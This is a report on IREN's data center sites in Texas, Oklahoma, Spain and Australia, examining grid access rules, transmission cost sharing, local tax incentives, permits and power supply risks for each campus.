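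The tax break may also matter to IREN. Since 2015, large data center projects in Texas have been able to claim a 20-year exemption from state sales tax, and 23 state senators back a bill to repeal it. In Lewis's example from November, the equipment for a megawatt of liquid-cooled IT capacity costs about $40 million, so the first 200 MW at Sweetwater would need roughly $8 billion of equipment. At the state rate of 6.25%, the tax on that would be $500 million. If IREN is counting on the exemption, it would want any repeal to spare existing projects, because it will be buying equipment for the first phase around September 2027.

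### Who pays for new lines

In Texas, a developer connecting to the grid generally pays for equipment that serves only its own site, such as its substation. When the wider network needs a new line, the utility builds it and recovers the cost over many years from all users of the ERCOT grid.

By 2013, Texas had built about $7 billion of lines to carry wind power from West Texas to its cities, and every ERCOT customer helped pay for them. Households got cheap wind power in return, but it's harder to explain to them why they should help pay for a line to a data center.

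ERCOT users share these costs mainly according to how much power they draw in four 15-minute intervals, one at the peak of each month from June to September. A large user that switches off in all four can avoid most of the charge, even if it uses the lines the rest of the year. This will be harder for AI data centers than for Bitcoin mines.

Abbott signed Senate Bill 6, the main Texas law on large electricity users, in June 2025. It applies mostly to sites of 75 MW or more. New projects must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control their site, make a financial commitment, and disclose whether they have similar requests elsewhere in Texas. The law also requires new large users to contribute to the cost of connecting them. It leaves the commission to decide how to share the cost of the wider network, and gives it until the end of 2026 to revise its rules.

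An example with round numbers shows what households and developers disagree about. Suppose the network costs $5 billion a year, peak demand is 80 GW, and data centers that would use 10 GW ask to join.

| Case | Network cost per year | Peak demand sharing the cost | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the data centers | $5.0 billion | 80 GW | $62.50 |
| They join and need few new lines | $5.4 billion | 90 GW | $60.00 |
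| They join and need many new lines | $6.0 billion | 90 GW | $66.67 |
| Utilities build a few lines, but the data centers avoid the peaks or never open | $5.4 billion | 80 GW | $67.50 |

Developers can point to the second row. A data center that runs all year pays toward lines that already exist, so other users' share can fall. In this example, everyone benefits as long as the new lines cost less than $625 million a year.

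Households have good reason to worry about the last row, because they would pay for lines to data centers that never opened. With almost 500 GW of requests, utilities could easily build lines for the wrong projects, so financial security and proof of a real customer are very important. Data centers can also raise the price of electricity until investors build more power plants, and a fairer way of charging for lines would not prevent that.

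Households have a stronger case against speculative projects and users that avoid the summer peaks than against a data center that pays its full share of the network's costs and runs for decades. IREN saved money as a Bitcoin miner by avoiding the peaks, but it will probably pay a larger share of those costs as an AI company.

### Who loses power first in a shortage

In February 2021, a winter storm shut down power plants and gas supplies across Texas, and more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost electricity, some for days. Texans who lived through it are easily persuaded that data centers shouldn't keep running while homes go without heat.

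In a power shortage, ERCOT first uses the power plants and paid cuts in demand available through its market. If those run out, Senate Bill 6 lets ERCOT order large users with enough backup generation to switch to it or cut their consumption. If power is still short, utilities begin forced outages. The law requires sites of 75 MW or more that connect after December 31, 2025 to have equipment that lets the utility cut them off at this stage, though certain critical industrial users are exempt.

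The law gives utilities the means to cut off very large users, but it doesn't guarantee that every data center will lose power before any household does. Switching off the first 300 MW at Sweetwater would free enough power for about 100,000 homes in cold weather, assuming each uses three kilowatts.

An AI data center with backup generators, which IREN plans for its GPUs, can keep running without grid power. It can therefore avoid a shutdown, which developers say would cost it more than a Bitcoin mine. The downsides are then mostly fuel costs, wear on the generators and local air pollution for a few hours or days. In emergencies this rare, households seem to have the stronger claim to grid power, provided ERCOT gives operators enough warning to switch over in an orderly way.

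### Rules that apply to a site already on the grid

The state's review poses less risk to IREN at sites that already draw power, but a live substation doesn't exempt a site from every requirement. The table compares IREN's three Texas sites.

| Rule | Childress | Sweetwater 1 | Sweetwater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT's pause on energizing | Not for its existing 750 MW | Probably not for the live substation | Yes, if it lasts until late 2027 |
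| Verification for Batch Zero | No, already running | Unclear | Yes |
| Equipment for forced cutoffs | No, connected in 2023 | Yes, connected in 2026 | Yes |
| Revised charges for transmission lines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A freeze on new state permits | For work that needs a new permit | Probably for later phases | Yes |

Sweetwater 1's status is the least clear. ERCOT is verifying projects that have "yet to energize", and IREN energized the substation in the spring. But IREN included Sweetwater 1 in its announcement of conditional status, which suggests that ERCOT had not finished verifying it. ERCOT may treat the connection and the full 1,400 MW separately. It did something similar with Ionic Digital, whose campus already had 234 MW of its planned 700 MW when the remaining 466 MW went through Batch Zero.

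The first 300 MW at Sweetwater 1 looks fairly safe. The grid connection is live, construction is under way, and IREN presumably has the permits it needed to start. A long permit freeze could still cause problems if IREN hasn't yet obtained air permits for the backup generators. A freeze is a bigger risk to the other 1,100 MW, because new buildings generally need new permits even when the power is already available.

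Sweetwater 2 has the least room for delay. ERCOT's quarterly stability studies have fixed deadlines, and projects that met the August 1 deadline were due to energize in the first quarter of the following year. On the same schedule, Sweetwater 2's substation, due in the last quarter of 2027, has to be ready for the study by May 1, 2027. If ERCOT moved Sweetwater 2 to Studied Load, IREN would find out how much power it could have no earlier than April 9, about three weeks before that deadline. If it missed the deadline, the substation would slip into 2028.

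## The Kiowa campus in Oklahoma: 1.6 GW outside the Texas grid

IREN plans a 1,600 MW campus outside Kiowa, a small town in southeastern Oklahoma about 140 miles from Dallas. It would be the company's second-largest site, after Sweetwater, and provide about a third of the planned 5 GW. IREN (2026) announced the campus in February and expects power from 2028. As of December 6, IREN had not announced the start of construction or a signed contract for the electricity, and the county had postponed a decision on the campus's tax break.

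### The site

Local officials know the campus as Project Emerald. Pittsburg County's *Notice to the Public of Two Public Hearings* (2026) describes a site of about 2,000 acres, divided into two phases. Jason Date, who manages the project for IREN, told residents that the buildings would cover about a tenth of the land and that the rest would be a buffer.

It isn't clear how much of this land IREN owns. The company had bought hundreds of acres by May, according to Hoodline's *Pittsburg County Fast-Tracks 2,000-Acre ‘Project Emerald’ Data Hub Gamble* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of local reporting. But Converge Digest's *IREN Orders $1.6B of Dell Blackwell Systems* describes the site as under option. Both could be right if IREN bought some parcels and has options on the others.

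Reports also differ on the campus's size. Hoodline reports that each phase will have 1.2 GW and cost about $25 billion. Two such phases would need 2.4 GW, 50% more than the 1.6 GW IREN says it has. Perhaps 1.2 GW is the IT capacity of the whole campus. At the Childress ratio, 1,600 MW gross supports 1,067 MW of computers, and a somewhat more efficient design could reach 1,200 MW. The $50 billion total for both phases probably includes most of the computers, because even 1,067 MW would cost $64 billion at IREN's example cost of $60 million per IT megawatt.

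### What "grid studies complete" means

IREN reported in its February results that the grid studies were complete, which means engineers have worked out which upgrades the campus would need. The studies are the third of the nine steps from choosing a site to earning revenue. Completing them doesn't oblige the utility to deliver the power or IREN to pay for it.

IREN added the 1,600 MW to its "secured" power on the day it announced the site. It had signed connection agreements for the power it counted in Texas. It hasn't announced one for Oklahoma, though it may have one. In August, Date told a reporter that IREN planned to secure its power through Public Service Company of Oklahoma (PSO), according to *Some data centers are building their own power plants* in the Kiowa County Press, a Colorado newspaper. The wording is the reporter's, but it suggests that at least one important agreement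 was still to come.

There is no public year-by-year schedule for the site's power. On its *Oklahoma* page, IREN says it expects to energize the substation in 2028 and increase the power from then. It could meet that schedule by drawing 100 MW at the end of 2028 and the rest in the 2030s. IREN also describes the site there as "grid-connected", but it won't be connected until the substation is energized.

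IREN wants to start building in 2027. If the first buildings at Kiowa take about 14 months, the pace of Horizon 1, they could be ready around the time the power arrives. That assumes IREN has a customer and the money by then.

### How a large user joins the Southwest Power Pool

The Southwest Power Pool (SPP) operates the grid in Oklahoma and 16 other states. It plans the high-voltage network and runs a wholesale market, but local utilities own most of the lines and many of the power plants. A large user therefore deals mainly with its utility. For Kiowa, the process runs roughly as follows:

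1. IREN asks PSO for service, and PSO asks SPP to study a new delivery point, the place where the campus would take power from the network.
2. SPP and PSO work out whether the lines can carry enough power to that point, and which upgrades they need.
3. PSO arranges enough generation to serve the campus along with its other customers, plus a reserve.
4. The Oklahoma Corporation Commission, the state's utility regulator, reviews the rates that PSO will charge and its plans to recover the cost of new plants.
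5. PSO and IREN build the lines and the substation.

The third step differs most from Texas. In SPP, each utility must show in advance that it has enough generation to meet its expected peak demand plus a margin. ERCOT's batch process checks whether the wires can carry the power, and Texas leaves building power plants to investors who hope to profit from high prices.

| | ERCOT, Texas | SPP and PSO, Oklahoma |
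|---|---|---|
| Who sells the power | Competing suppliers | Usually the local regulated utility |
| Who makes sure there are enough power plants | Mostly the market | The utility, under SPP's reserve rules |
| How the user pays for generation | Market prices or a private contract | Rates reviewed by the state |
| Main bottleneck for a new site | Capacity on the lines | Lines and generation |

SPP's reserve margin is 16% in summer and, from the winter of 2026–27, 36% in winter, when gas supplies can freeze and many plants can fail at once. If Kiowa drew its full 1,600 MW at the winter peak, PSO would need about 2,180 MW of dependable capacity to cover it. PSO's system has peaked at a little over 4,000 MW in recent years, so Kiowa alone would increase the utility's demand by well over a third.

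To speed up the studies, SPP's board approved a separate route for very large users in 2025, with a 90-day target for the study. IREN probably finished most of its studies under the older rules. Faster studies let a developer learn sooner what it needs, but power plants still take years to build.

### Where the generation would come from

The Kiamichi station, a gas power plant of about 1,200 MW that opened in 2003, is near Kiowa. High-voltage lines therefore run through the area, which may be one reason IREN chose it. But the plant already serves other users, and building a data center nearby doesn't add supply. SPP expects demand across its region to grow faster than supply.

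PSO can buy existing plants, sign contracts with independent generators, or build its own, but each option has limits. An existing plant may already serve other customers, and solar and wind farms count for much less than their full capacity toward the winter reserve. Gas plants count for more, but Joshua Rhodes, an energy researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Kiowa County Press that a buyer who isn't already in line for one probably won't get it until the 2030s. If PSO hasn't already arranged the capacity, it looks unlikely to supply the full 1,600 MW soon after 2028.

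IREN could try to generate its own power. Since 2025, Oklahoma has let large users build power plants on their own sites, as long as they use some natural gas. Brad Boles, a state representative who co-wrote the law, expects such a plant to take three to five years. Date said IREN preferred the grid as the most efficient and reliable source. That seems right, since the company already has to raise billions of dollars for chips.

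### Special rates for data centers

A utility normally recovers the cost of a power plant through customers' rates over 30 years or more. Suppose PSO built 2,180 MW of gas plants for Kiowa at $2.5 million per megawatt, or about $5.5 billion. If IREN left after ten years, PSO would still have about two thirds of that to recover, and households could end up paying it.

Oklahoma passed the Data Center Consumer Ratepayer Protection Act to prevent this. Governor Kevin Stitt signed it in May 2026, and it took effect on July 1, according to *Oklahoma Is Walling Off Data Centers*, a post on the investor's blog infrathesis. New users of 75 MW or more must pay, under long-term contracts, for the wires, substations and generation they require. Sixty days before buying land, they must also notify regulators, the county and everyone within five miles. That rule came too late to cover the land IREN had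 bought by May, but it may apply to any parcel the company still has to buy.

PSO needs a separate set of rates, called a large-load tariff, for these users. Regulators were still reviewing tariffs from the state's utilities in August. Foley's *Proposed Legislation Pending in Oklahoma State Legislature*, a law firm's summary written before the bill passed, lists a ten-year service commitment and potentially significant credit requirements as expected terms, though the final terms may differ.

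A ten-year commitment would outlast IREN's customer contracts, which run for three to five years. If those customers left and nobody replaced them, IREN would still owe PSO for the power. It would also have to meet PSO's credit requirements despite a record of losses. For households, even ten years may be too short, because the plant lasts 30. In the example above, the utility needs a longer contract, a large exit fee or good reason to believe that someone else will want the power.

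OG&E, another large Oklahoma utility, signed a contract to supply three Google data centers and planned to base its large-load tariff on that contract, according to Blackridge Research's *OG&E Signs Contract with Google to Power Three Oklahoma Data Centers*. Google is also building two solar farms, which it can afford more easily than IREN can.

### Why IREN wanted a second grid

Before Kiowa, Texas accounted for 2,750 MW of IREN's 2,910 MW, or 94%. Kiowa reduced that share to 61%. IREN presented the site as a way to diversify beyond ERCOT, according to MarketBeat's *IREN Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). An analyst on the same call asked how ERCOT's planned batch process would affect Sweetwater, so IREN had good reason to want an alternative. IREN also cited SPP's low electricity prices and large share of renewable power, and the site's fast network links, according to the summary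 in StatementDog's *IREN Ltd (IREN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

The choice of Oklahoma looked better by August, when Governor Abbott's order stopped ERCOT from approving new connections. The order does not apply there. The campus would also be unaffected by a moratorium under Gina Hinojosa, a change in how ERCOT charges for its lines, or the loss of the Texas sales tax exemption.

The two grids' physical risks overlap more. The storm that blacked out much of Texas in February 2021 also forced SPP to order rolling outages, though much shorter ones. Kiowa is only about 300 miles from Sweetwater, and both grids depend heavily on gas in cold weather. A second grid also would not protect IREN from late chip deliveries, a fall in the price of computing or lenders' doubts about the company.

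Kiowa's political risk partly overlaps with the risk in Texas, because people in both states object to data centers for similar reasons. In spring 2026, Oklahoma City, Tulsa and Pawhuska all paused new projects, though none of these city rules apply at Kiowa. Tulsa's pause runs to December 31, and the city could extend it (Meza, 2026, *Tulsa's pause on data centers expires this year*).

Rural projects can face fewer controls. The Frontier's *This rural Oklahoma town doesn’t want a data center* (2026) describes another project outside city limits, where the county has little say over land use and the town was considering annexation to gain some control. In late September, Grady County's commissioners voted against setting up a planning commission that could regulate data centers (Siatkowski, *Grady County votes against creating planning commission to regulate data centers*, 2026). Local opposition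 can also fail in cities, as it did when Piedmont's council voted 4–1 to rezone nearly 1,300 acres for data centers (Focal News, *Piedmont Council Rezones Nearly 1,300 Acres for Data Centers Over Residents' Objections*, December 4, 2026).

### The county postpones the tax break

In Pittsburg County, the dispute has centered on property tax. IREN asked the county to create two tax incentive districts, one for each phase, which could last up to 25 years. Its property tax would fall by 85%, but only if it reached certain levels of electrical capacity. IREN would also make community payments, starting at about $200,000 in 2027, and cover any shortfall if tax receipts fell below projections.

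A county review committee voted unanimously on April 21 to let other bodies consider the plan's incentives. McAlester Radio's *Pittsburg County AI Data Center Project Continues Moving Forward* (2026) overstated that result the next day by calling the project "approved". The school, career training, health and library boards and the county commissioners would each still have to vote, according to KJRH's *'Project Emerald'*, a Tulsa television report.

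About 200 people came to the last public hearing on June 22, and a clear majority of the speakers strongly opposed the project. KJRH's *Commissioners put brakes on incentives for hyperscale data center* reported that the commissioners then postponed the vote so the review committee could examine new cost estimates. As of December 6, there was no public sign that they had voted.

IREN estimated that the campus would bring the county and local nonprofits $24 million a year, about $550 for each of the county's roughly 44,000 residents. The superintendent of Kiowa's schools, who had visited Childress, expected a significant effect on the school budget. Tulsa County accepted much less per phase for a smaller project. Instead of property tax in the districts, the developer there pays $1.5 million a year per phase, rising 1% annually, plus $500,000 for the community, according to Public Radio Tulsa's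 *Tulsa County Commissioners unanimously pass Project Clydesdale* (2025).

One opponent called the Kiowa plan "a tax avoidance structure written by the developer's attorneys". If the $24 million is the 15% of the tax that IREN would still pay, the full bill would be $160 million, and local bodies would forgo $136 million a year. With just over 100 permanent jobs at the campus, that is more than $1 million per job each year. These estimates may be too low, since $160 million is only 0.3% of a $50 billion investment.

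Whether this is a bad deal depends on whether IREN would build without it. If it wouldn't, the county is comparing $24 million with the small amount it now collects from ranchland. But at the rate in IREN's recent contracts, $20 million per IT megawatt, a full campus would earn over $21 billion a year. The $136 million is less than 1% of that, and IREN would probably care more about getting power a few months earlier. The county seems to have room to ask for more, although developers can take their projects to a county that asks for less.

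Water is the other local worry. IREN plans closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same liquid instead of constantly evaporating fresh water. Date told the committee that Kiowa had enough water for normal operations and that trucks could bring in more. Candice Crutchfield, who chairs the rural water district, complained that nobody had given her board the details and wanted the company to pay for any new infrastructure. In February, the nearby city of McAlester had dropped talks on selling 6 million gallons of untreated water to an intermediary, which said the water was for cooling IREN's campus. The city cited a lack of information, according to infrathesis.

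### What would show progress

A signed service agreement with PSO would be the best evidence, especially if it set out how many megawatts PSO must deliver each year and what either side owes if it is late. Other documents to look for are:

- an approved PSO tariff for large users, and an application to the Corporation Commission for new generation that counts Kiowa in its forecast;
- an SPP study or transmission plan that lists the upgrades, their cost and their completion dates;
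- votes by the commissioners and the other local boards on the tax districts;
- deeds for the remaining land, permits for construction and backup generators, and orders for transformers.

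## Spain: buying 490 MW of grid access

IREN mostly developed its own sites in North America and took them through the grid process itself, but in Spain it bought a company that had already done much of this work. On May 7, 2026, the same day as the Nvidia deals, IREN announced that it was acquiring Nostrum Group, a data center developer with 490 MW of grid access. The largest site is a planned 300 MW campus at Badajoz, near the Portuguese border. In late October IREN still had no license for the buildings. By early December it owned the land and had a license to level it.

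The purchase brought IREN's total to exactly 5 GW, adding Nostrum's 490 MW to the 4,510 MW at IREN's sites in Canada, Texas and Oklahoma. IREN counted the Spanish power as its own on May 7, but did not complete the purchase until June 15.

### What IREN bought

Nostrum's legal name is Ingenostrum. It started in 2009 as a renewable energy developer, according to Converge Digest's *IREN expands into Europe with Nostrum Group acquisition*, and later moved into data centers. The investment firm Andera Partners, which bought into the company in 2023 and has now sold it, calls it one of Europe's leading platforms for developing, building and operating data centers. But Converge Digest reported that Nostrum had no data center in operation in 2025. Its experience was in finding land and getting permits and grid connections, which solar farms and data centers both need.

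IREN did not give a price when it announced the completed purchase, and BeBeez's *Iren completes acquisition of Spanish data center developer Nostrum* (2026) reported that the companies had not shared the terms. The cost per megawatt of buying grid access in Spain therefore cannot be compared with IREN's cost of developing it in Texas.

More than 50 employees in development, engineering, construction and operations came with the company. In May, IREN said that Nostrum's chief executive, Gabriel Nebreda, would lead its European business. Nebreda had worked in European energy for nearly two decades, including as head of EDP's solar company. In October, IREN named Roberto Purcaro executive director for Europe, according to El Español's *La plataforma de AI Cloud IREN nombra a Ángel Corcóstegui presidente* (2026). Purcaro's appointment suggests that Nebreda no longer led the European business.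 Ángel Corcóstegui, a former chief executive of Banco Santander, became chairman of IREN Europe.

### Six sites and two sets of megawatts

IREN's announcements give only the 490 MW total, and outside reports on individual sites disagree. *Nostrum Acquired by Iren in Completed Deal* (Oladimeji, 2026) lists projects in six places. BeBeez's site figures add up to 517 MW, which matches Oladimeji's list if Badajoz and Cáceres have 214 MW each.

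These are probably IT megawatts. Every other report describes Badajoz as a 300 MW campus, and 300 divided by 214 is 1.4, a plausible ratio of gross power to IT capacity. The last column applies that ratio to all six sites.

| Site | Status | Reported MW | Gross MW at a ratio of 1.4 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Badajoz, Extremadura | Land bought, groundworks licensed | 214 | 300 |
| Cáceres, Extremadura | Planned | 214 | 300 |
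| Guadalajara, near Madrid | Planned | 29 | 41 |
| Pinto, near Madrid | Planned | 21 | 29 |
| Zamudio, near Bilbao | Planned | 21 | 29 |
| Galicia | Possibly running in part | 18 | 25 |
| **Total** | | **517** | **724** |

If this is right, the six sites would need about 230 MW more than the 490 MW IREN calls secured. That extra power would be part of the development pipeline of more than a gigawatt that IREN listed separately in May. The pipeline has no connection rights yet.

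Cáceres may account for most of the difference. Converge Digest lists the CC Green project there at 150 MW, half the figure in the table. Nostrum may have grid rights for 150 MW and plans for 300. If so, Badajoz and Cáceres would supply 450 of the 490 MW. Either Guadalajara or Galicia could supply the remaining 40 MW, since Oladimeji reported that the Galician site would grow to that size.

Oladimeji also reported that 8.5 MW in Galicia, less than 2% of the Spanish total, was already live. This could be consistent with Converge Digest's account if the site opened in 2026. In June, IREN described the whole 490 MW as "secured, grid-connected power". That can't be literally true of Badajoz, where the region gave its first approval for the electrical equipment only in August.

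### How a large user gets grid access in Spain

A large electricity user in Spain needs two permits. The access permit lets it draw a set amount of power at a specific point, or node, on the grid. The connection permit sets the technical terms and cost of linking its site to that node.

Red Eléctrica, which owns and operates the high-voltage transmission grid, reviews and decides on requests to connect to it. Local distribution companies handle requests at lower voltages but must consult Red Eléctrica if the extra demand would affect its lines. The regulator, CNMC, sets the method for calculating a node's capacity and settles disputes when a grid company refuses a request. The government decides which new transmission lines to build.

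Grid companies normally deal with requests in the order they arrive. This favors developers who apply early, whether or not they have a customer or the money to build. In December 2023 the government tried to discourage speculative requests with Royal Decree-law 8/2023, which made three changes for large users:

- A developer connecting at 36 kilovolts or more has to deposit €40 for each kilowatt it requests.
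- Access rights lapse after five years unless the user has contracted for at least half of the power.
- If large users ask for more power than a transmission node can supply, the government can hold a tender and choose between the projects on their merits.

The deposit is €12 million for 300 MW and would be €19.6 million for 490 MW. That is €40,000 per megawatt, about five times what IREN had paid in deposits for Sweetwater 1 by June 2025. The deposit is still tiny compared with the cost of the chips.

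The five-year limit probably does more to make developers build. For Badajoz, IREN would have to contract for at least 150 MW, and a user pays fixed charges on its contracted power even if it leaves the computers off. If the permit was issued in early 2024, it would lapse in early 2029. IREN plans to open Badajoz in 2028, so such a permit would allow a delay of some months but not several years. IREN's announcements don't include the dates of Nostrum's permits.

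Existing permits are valuable because new ones have become hard to get. In September 2025 Spain's distribution companies published their first maps of capacity for new demand, and their trade association, Aelec, reported that 83.4% of the nodes were full. A node can count as full while its lines are lightly loaded, because the grid company must reserve capacity for permit holders who haven't built anything. CNMC postponed the equivalent figures for the transmission grid to 2026.

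### Changes after the blackout of April 2025

On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their power for much of a day. Investigators found that voltage had risen too high and power plants had disconnected to prevent damage. This raised the voltage further and caused more plants to disconnect. Spain had enough generation, but the plants and grid equipment that should have limited the voltage did not hold it down enough.

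Most of the changes that followed concerned power plants. In June 2025 CNMC approved rules that let wind and solar farms help control voltage, which until then had mainly been the job of conventional plants. The government issued a broader emergency decree the same month. Parliament rejected it in July, but the government brought back some of the measures in November.

The blackout also matters for data centers because a sudden loss of demand raises the voltage, just as a loss of generation lowers the frequency. When the voltage dips briefly, a data center's protection system may switch all its computers to batteries. If several large data centers do this together, the grid loses hundreds of megawatts of demand within about a second. Grid operators therefore have good reason to require data centers to stay connected through short dips, and ERCOT's dynamic models serve a similar purpose in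 Texas. IREN would have to account for this when designing the power supply at Badajoz.

### The government's draft decree on data centers

A decree the government proposed on August 27, 2026 may bring a bigger change for IREN. According to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno plantea impulsar los centros de datos sostenibles, eficientes y soberanos* (2026), the decree would apply to data centers above 1 MW. Operators that broke it would pay rising surcharges and could eventually lose their grid access.

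In its AI strategy, the Spanish government expects the country to have about 2.5 GW of computing by 2030, which would need 3.5 to 4 GW of electricity. Data centers have received more than 12 GW of grid access rights since 2021, over three times as much. The ministry concludes that Spain has far more requests than it needs and can choose the best projects.

Under the hardest requirement, renewable plants installed in the 18 months before a data center opens would have to supply at least 80% of its electricity in every hour of operation. The operator could build the plants or sign a long-term contract with their owner. The requirement would apply until renewables supplied more than 90% of Spain's electricity.

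At full load, Badajoz would need 240 MW of new renewable power every hour, day and night. Extremadura has plenty of sun, but solar panels produce nothing at night, and it isn't clear whether solar power stored in batteries would count, because the ministry specifies power generated in the same hour. Wind farms can generate at night, but their output varies a great deal, so IREN would need contracts for several times 240 MW of wind capacity, probably spread across the country. A yearly target would be much easier to meet, because surplus solar power in July could offset a shortage in January.

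The rule requires data centers to bring their own supply, which the government argues will protect other customers from higher bills. If data centers add demand faster than developers add renewable plants, gas plants have to run more often. Gas then sets the market price in more hours, and households and factories pay more.

People in Extremadura object that the region already exports much of the electricity it generates. In *Por qué el decreto del Gobierno pone en riesgo la inversión*, Zambrano (2026) argued that the hourly requirement and the demand for new plants threatened projects in five places, including Badajoz and Cáceres. The conservative People's Party, which governs the region, warned that Extremadura could lose major investments, according to Región Digital's *PP* (2026). The region understandably wants the jobs as well as the solar farms. But consumers elsewhere in Spain already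 use the exported power, and if a data center in Badajoz took it, other plants would have to replace it. The government has the better argument on that point, although an hourly requirement may be stricter than necessary.

The draft would also affect projects that already have grid access. Those still under development would have six months to prove they comply, or could give up their access and get the deposit back. Badajoz would almost certainly be one of these. If the decree took effect as drafted, IREN would have to arrange its renewable supply within those six months, well before the campus earned anything. The draft was still in dispute at the end of September.

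Under the draft, the operator would also have to be based in the EU, keep its operating data there, and guard against access by foreign authorities that European law doesn't allow. IREN Europe could meet the first condition, but the last is harder for a Nasdaq-listed group with most of its business in Texas, because US law can require a company under its jurisdiction to hand over data it stores abroad. This could also matter commercially, since Nebreda spoke in the purchase announcement of serving "sovereign AI programs", in which governments want computing under their own control.

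### Cheap power, lower building costs and European customers

On its May results call, IREN gave four reasons for starting in Spain: supportive AI policy, abundant renewables, lower building costs and good connections to the rest of Europe. The policy looked less supportive within four months, when the government published its draft.

Spain has cheap electricity by European standards, with a wholesale price that averaged about €65 per megawatt-hour in 2025, against about €89 in Germany. A 300 MW campus at full load would save about €63 million a year at the Spanish price. That is less than 2% of the nearly $4.3 billion a year that Badajoz would bring in at the $20 million per IT megawatt in IREN's recent contracts. IREN would lose far more if it had to wait an extra year for power in Germany.

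Lower building costs would similarly have a limited effect, because the building accounts for a third of the cost of a liquid-cooled megawatt in the example that IREN's finance chief gave in November. The chips and related equipment cost about the same in Badajoz as in Texas. If construction were 20% cheaper in Spain, the whole project would cost about 7% less.

Data Center Map's *IREN Evergreen* puts the investment in Badajoz at €1.913 billion, or €8.9 million per IT megawatt. This is roughly half the $20 million in IREN's example, but the figures may not cover the same things. The €1.913 billion appears in a description of Nostrum's original project, and IREN may well want denser and more expensive halls. That figure also can't include the GPUs, which would cost several times as much.

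Distance from northern Europe should be a minor problem. Badajoz is about 1,750 kilometers from Frankfurt in a straight line, and light travels through fiber at around 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the cable route is 50% longer than the straight line, a signal takes about 26 milliseconds for a round trip. A chatbot usually takes several hundred milliseconds to start answering, so few users would notice. Training is even less sensitive to the delay, as long as all the chips working on one job are on the same site. Daniel Roberts told investors in May that IREN had discussed training models in Australia for customers elsewhere.

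Some work needs to be closer. A bank that keeps two copies of a database exactly in sync usually wants the computers within about 100 kilometers of each other, and some industrial and financial systems need an answer within a few milliseconds. IREN's smaller sites near Madrid and Bilbao would suit local customers with these needs better than Badajoz.

IREN's strongest reason is Roberts's point that, in Europe, available power and connection times increasingly decide where customers can go. The crowded Spanish grid supports this argument, since IREN already has permits that its competitors would struggle to get. But the same crowding may make it hard for IREN to turn Nostrum's pipeline into secured power.

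### Water and local support

Water is a sensitive subject in southwestern Spain, which has long, dry summers. The best-known Spanish campaign against data centers, Tu Nube Seca Mi Río ("Your Cloud Is Drying Up My River"), began over a Meta project in Talavera de la Reina, in the region next to Extremadura.

A data center can avoid using much water by cooling its coolant with fans, as a car radiator does. This works only if the coolant is hotter than the air outside. Afternoons in Badajoz reach about 35°C on average in July and pass 40°C in heat waves. Nvidia designs its Vera Rubin racks to be cooled by water as warm as 45°C, so fans could be enough for nearly all of the year. On the hottest days the campus might need refrigeration, which uses more electricity, or evaporation, which uses more water. The draft decree would require the top European grade for both energy and water efficiency,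 so IREN couldn't simply save one by using more of the other.

Local officials strongly support the project. In Región Digital's *El Centro de datos de Iren será "gran proyecto tractor"* (2026), Ignacio Gragera, the mayor of Badajoz, called it a "gran proyecto tractor", a project that would pull the local economy along. In November 2025 the regional government declared it a business project of regional interest, a status meant to speed up the paperwork. IREN has had a much easier reception there than in Pittsburg County, Oklahoma. But the mayor and the regional government want the investment, and their support doesn't show what residents think about the water or the power lines.

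### What still has to happen at Badajoz

Kent Draper, IREN's chief commercial officer, told an analyst in May that the company had secured the power and sites in Spain but still had to finish the designs and permits before construction could begin. He said this work was well advanced at several sites.

The land at Badajoz was described as "secured" before Nostrum had completed the purchase. Nostrum's subsidiary Data Riocaya signed the deed on November 6, according to Región Digital's *La Junta de Extremadura formaliza la venta de cuatro parcelas* (2026), buying four plots in the city's logistics park from the regional government's development company. Nostrum may well have had a reservation or an option before then, which would have made the purchase fairly safe.

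The plots cover 198,605 square meters, or 49 acres. Sweetwater 1 has 1,700 acres for 1,400 MW, so IREN has to fit about seven times as much power on each acre at Badajoz. Draper expected European sites to be "slightly more condensed" but thought IREN could still use its standard modular design. IREN may have to stack buildings there or place them much closer together than in Texas.

Región Digital reported that IREN had a license only to level the site and prepare the foundations, and did not yet have one for the buildings. In October, the headline of Economía Digital's *El gigante australiano IREN obtiene la licencia para levantar un centro* (2026) overstated this by saying that IREN had a license to put up the data center. Converge Digest had earlier given mid-2026 as the target for the building permit, so the permit was already late.

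The electrical equipment needs separate approval. Spanish law requires one authorization for the project, another for construction, and a third before the equipment goes into service. Región Digital's *Autorización administrativa previa para infraestructuras de consumo Data Center en Badajoz* (2026) reported that the region granted the first on August 26. The company has to follow the design it submitted and get approval for any changes, so IREN may need the region's approval before it reworks Nostrum's electrical design to suit its own buildings or newer chips.

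IREN expected to start work between late 2026 and early 2027 and is targeting first operations in 2028, according to Telecompaper's *Iren to build 300 MW data centre campus in Spain*. If the first building at Badajoz took 14 months, as Horizon 1 did, and the remaining permits came through during the groundworks, it could open in spring 2028. IREN could meet its target by opening only a small part of the 300 MW.

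In May, Draper told investors that existing and new customers were already asking for capacity in Europe. IREN reported in August that development at Badajoz was "progressing" but did not name a customer for the site, and neither did Región Digital in its reports on the license and the land. IREN can level the ground and perhaps start a first building without a customer, as it did at Childress. But filling the campus with 214 MW of computers would cost about $8.6 billion at the prices in IREN's November example, and IREN relies on customer contracts to borrow that much.

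## Australia: an 800 MW site planned for 2028

On June 3, 2026, IREN (2026) announced that it had signed a connection agreement for its first Australian campus, an 800 MW site at Bundey, about 80 miles northeast of Adelaide in South Australia. The campus came too late to count toward the 5 GW that IREN announced with Nvidia. On May 7, the company still described its Australian projects as advancing toward a connection agreement. Bundey raised IREN's stated total to 5.8 GW. IREN expects the first power there in 2028, but by December 6 it had not announced a customer or the start of construction.

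### What IREN signed

Allens (2026), the law firm that advised IREN on the document, confirmed that it is a transmission connection agreement. IREN called the other party only "the utility", but Baxtel, a data center directory, identifies it as ElectraNet, which owns South Australia's high-voltage network.

The agreement gives IREN four "feeder exits", points where a customer attaches its own lines, at the 330-kilovolt Bundey substation. If the 800 MW load were spread evenly, each line would carry 200 MW. If one line failed, the other three would each carry about 267 MW, well within the normal range for that voltage. IREN expects the existing network to support the full load without upgrades.

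Bundey is therefore further along than Kiowa in Oklahoma, where IREN counts 1,600 MW as secured although it has not announced a signed agreement. But the Bundey agreement is conditional. IREN planned to begin early works and order equipment while it obtained regulatory approvals and met the conditions. It has not published the conditions or said what happens if it fails to meet them.

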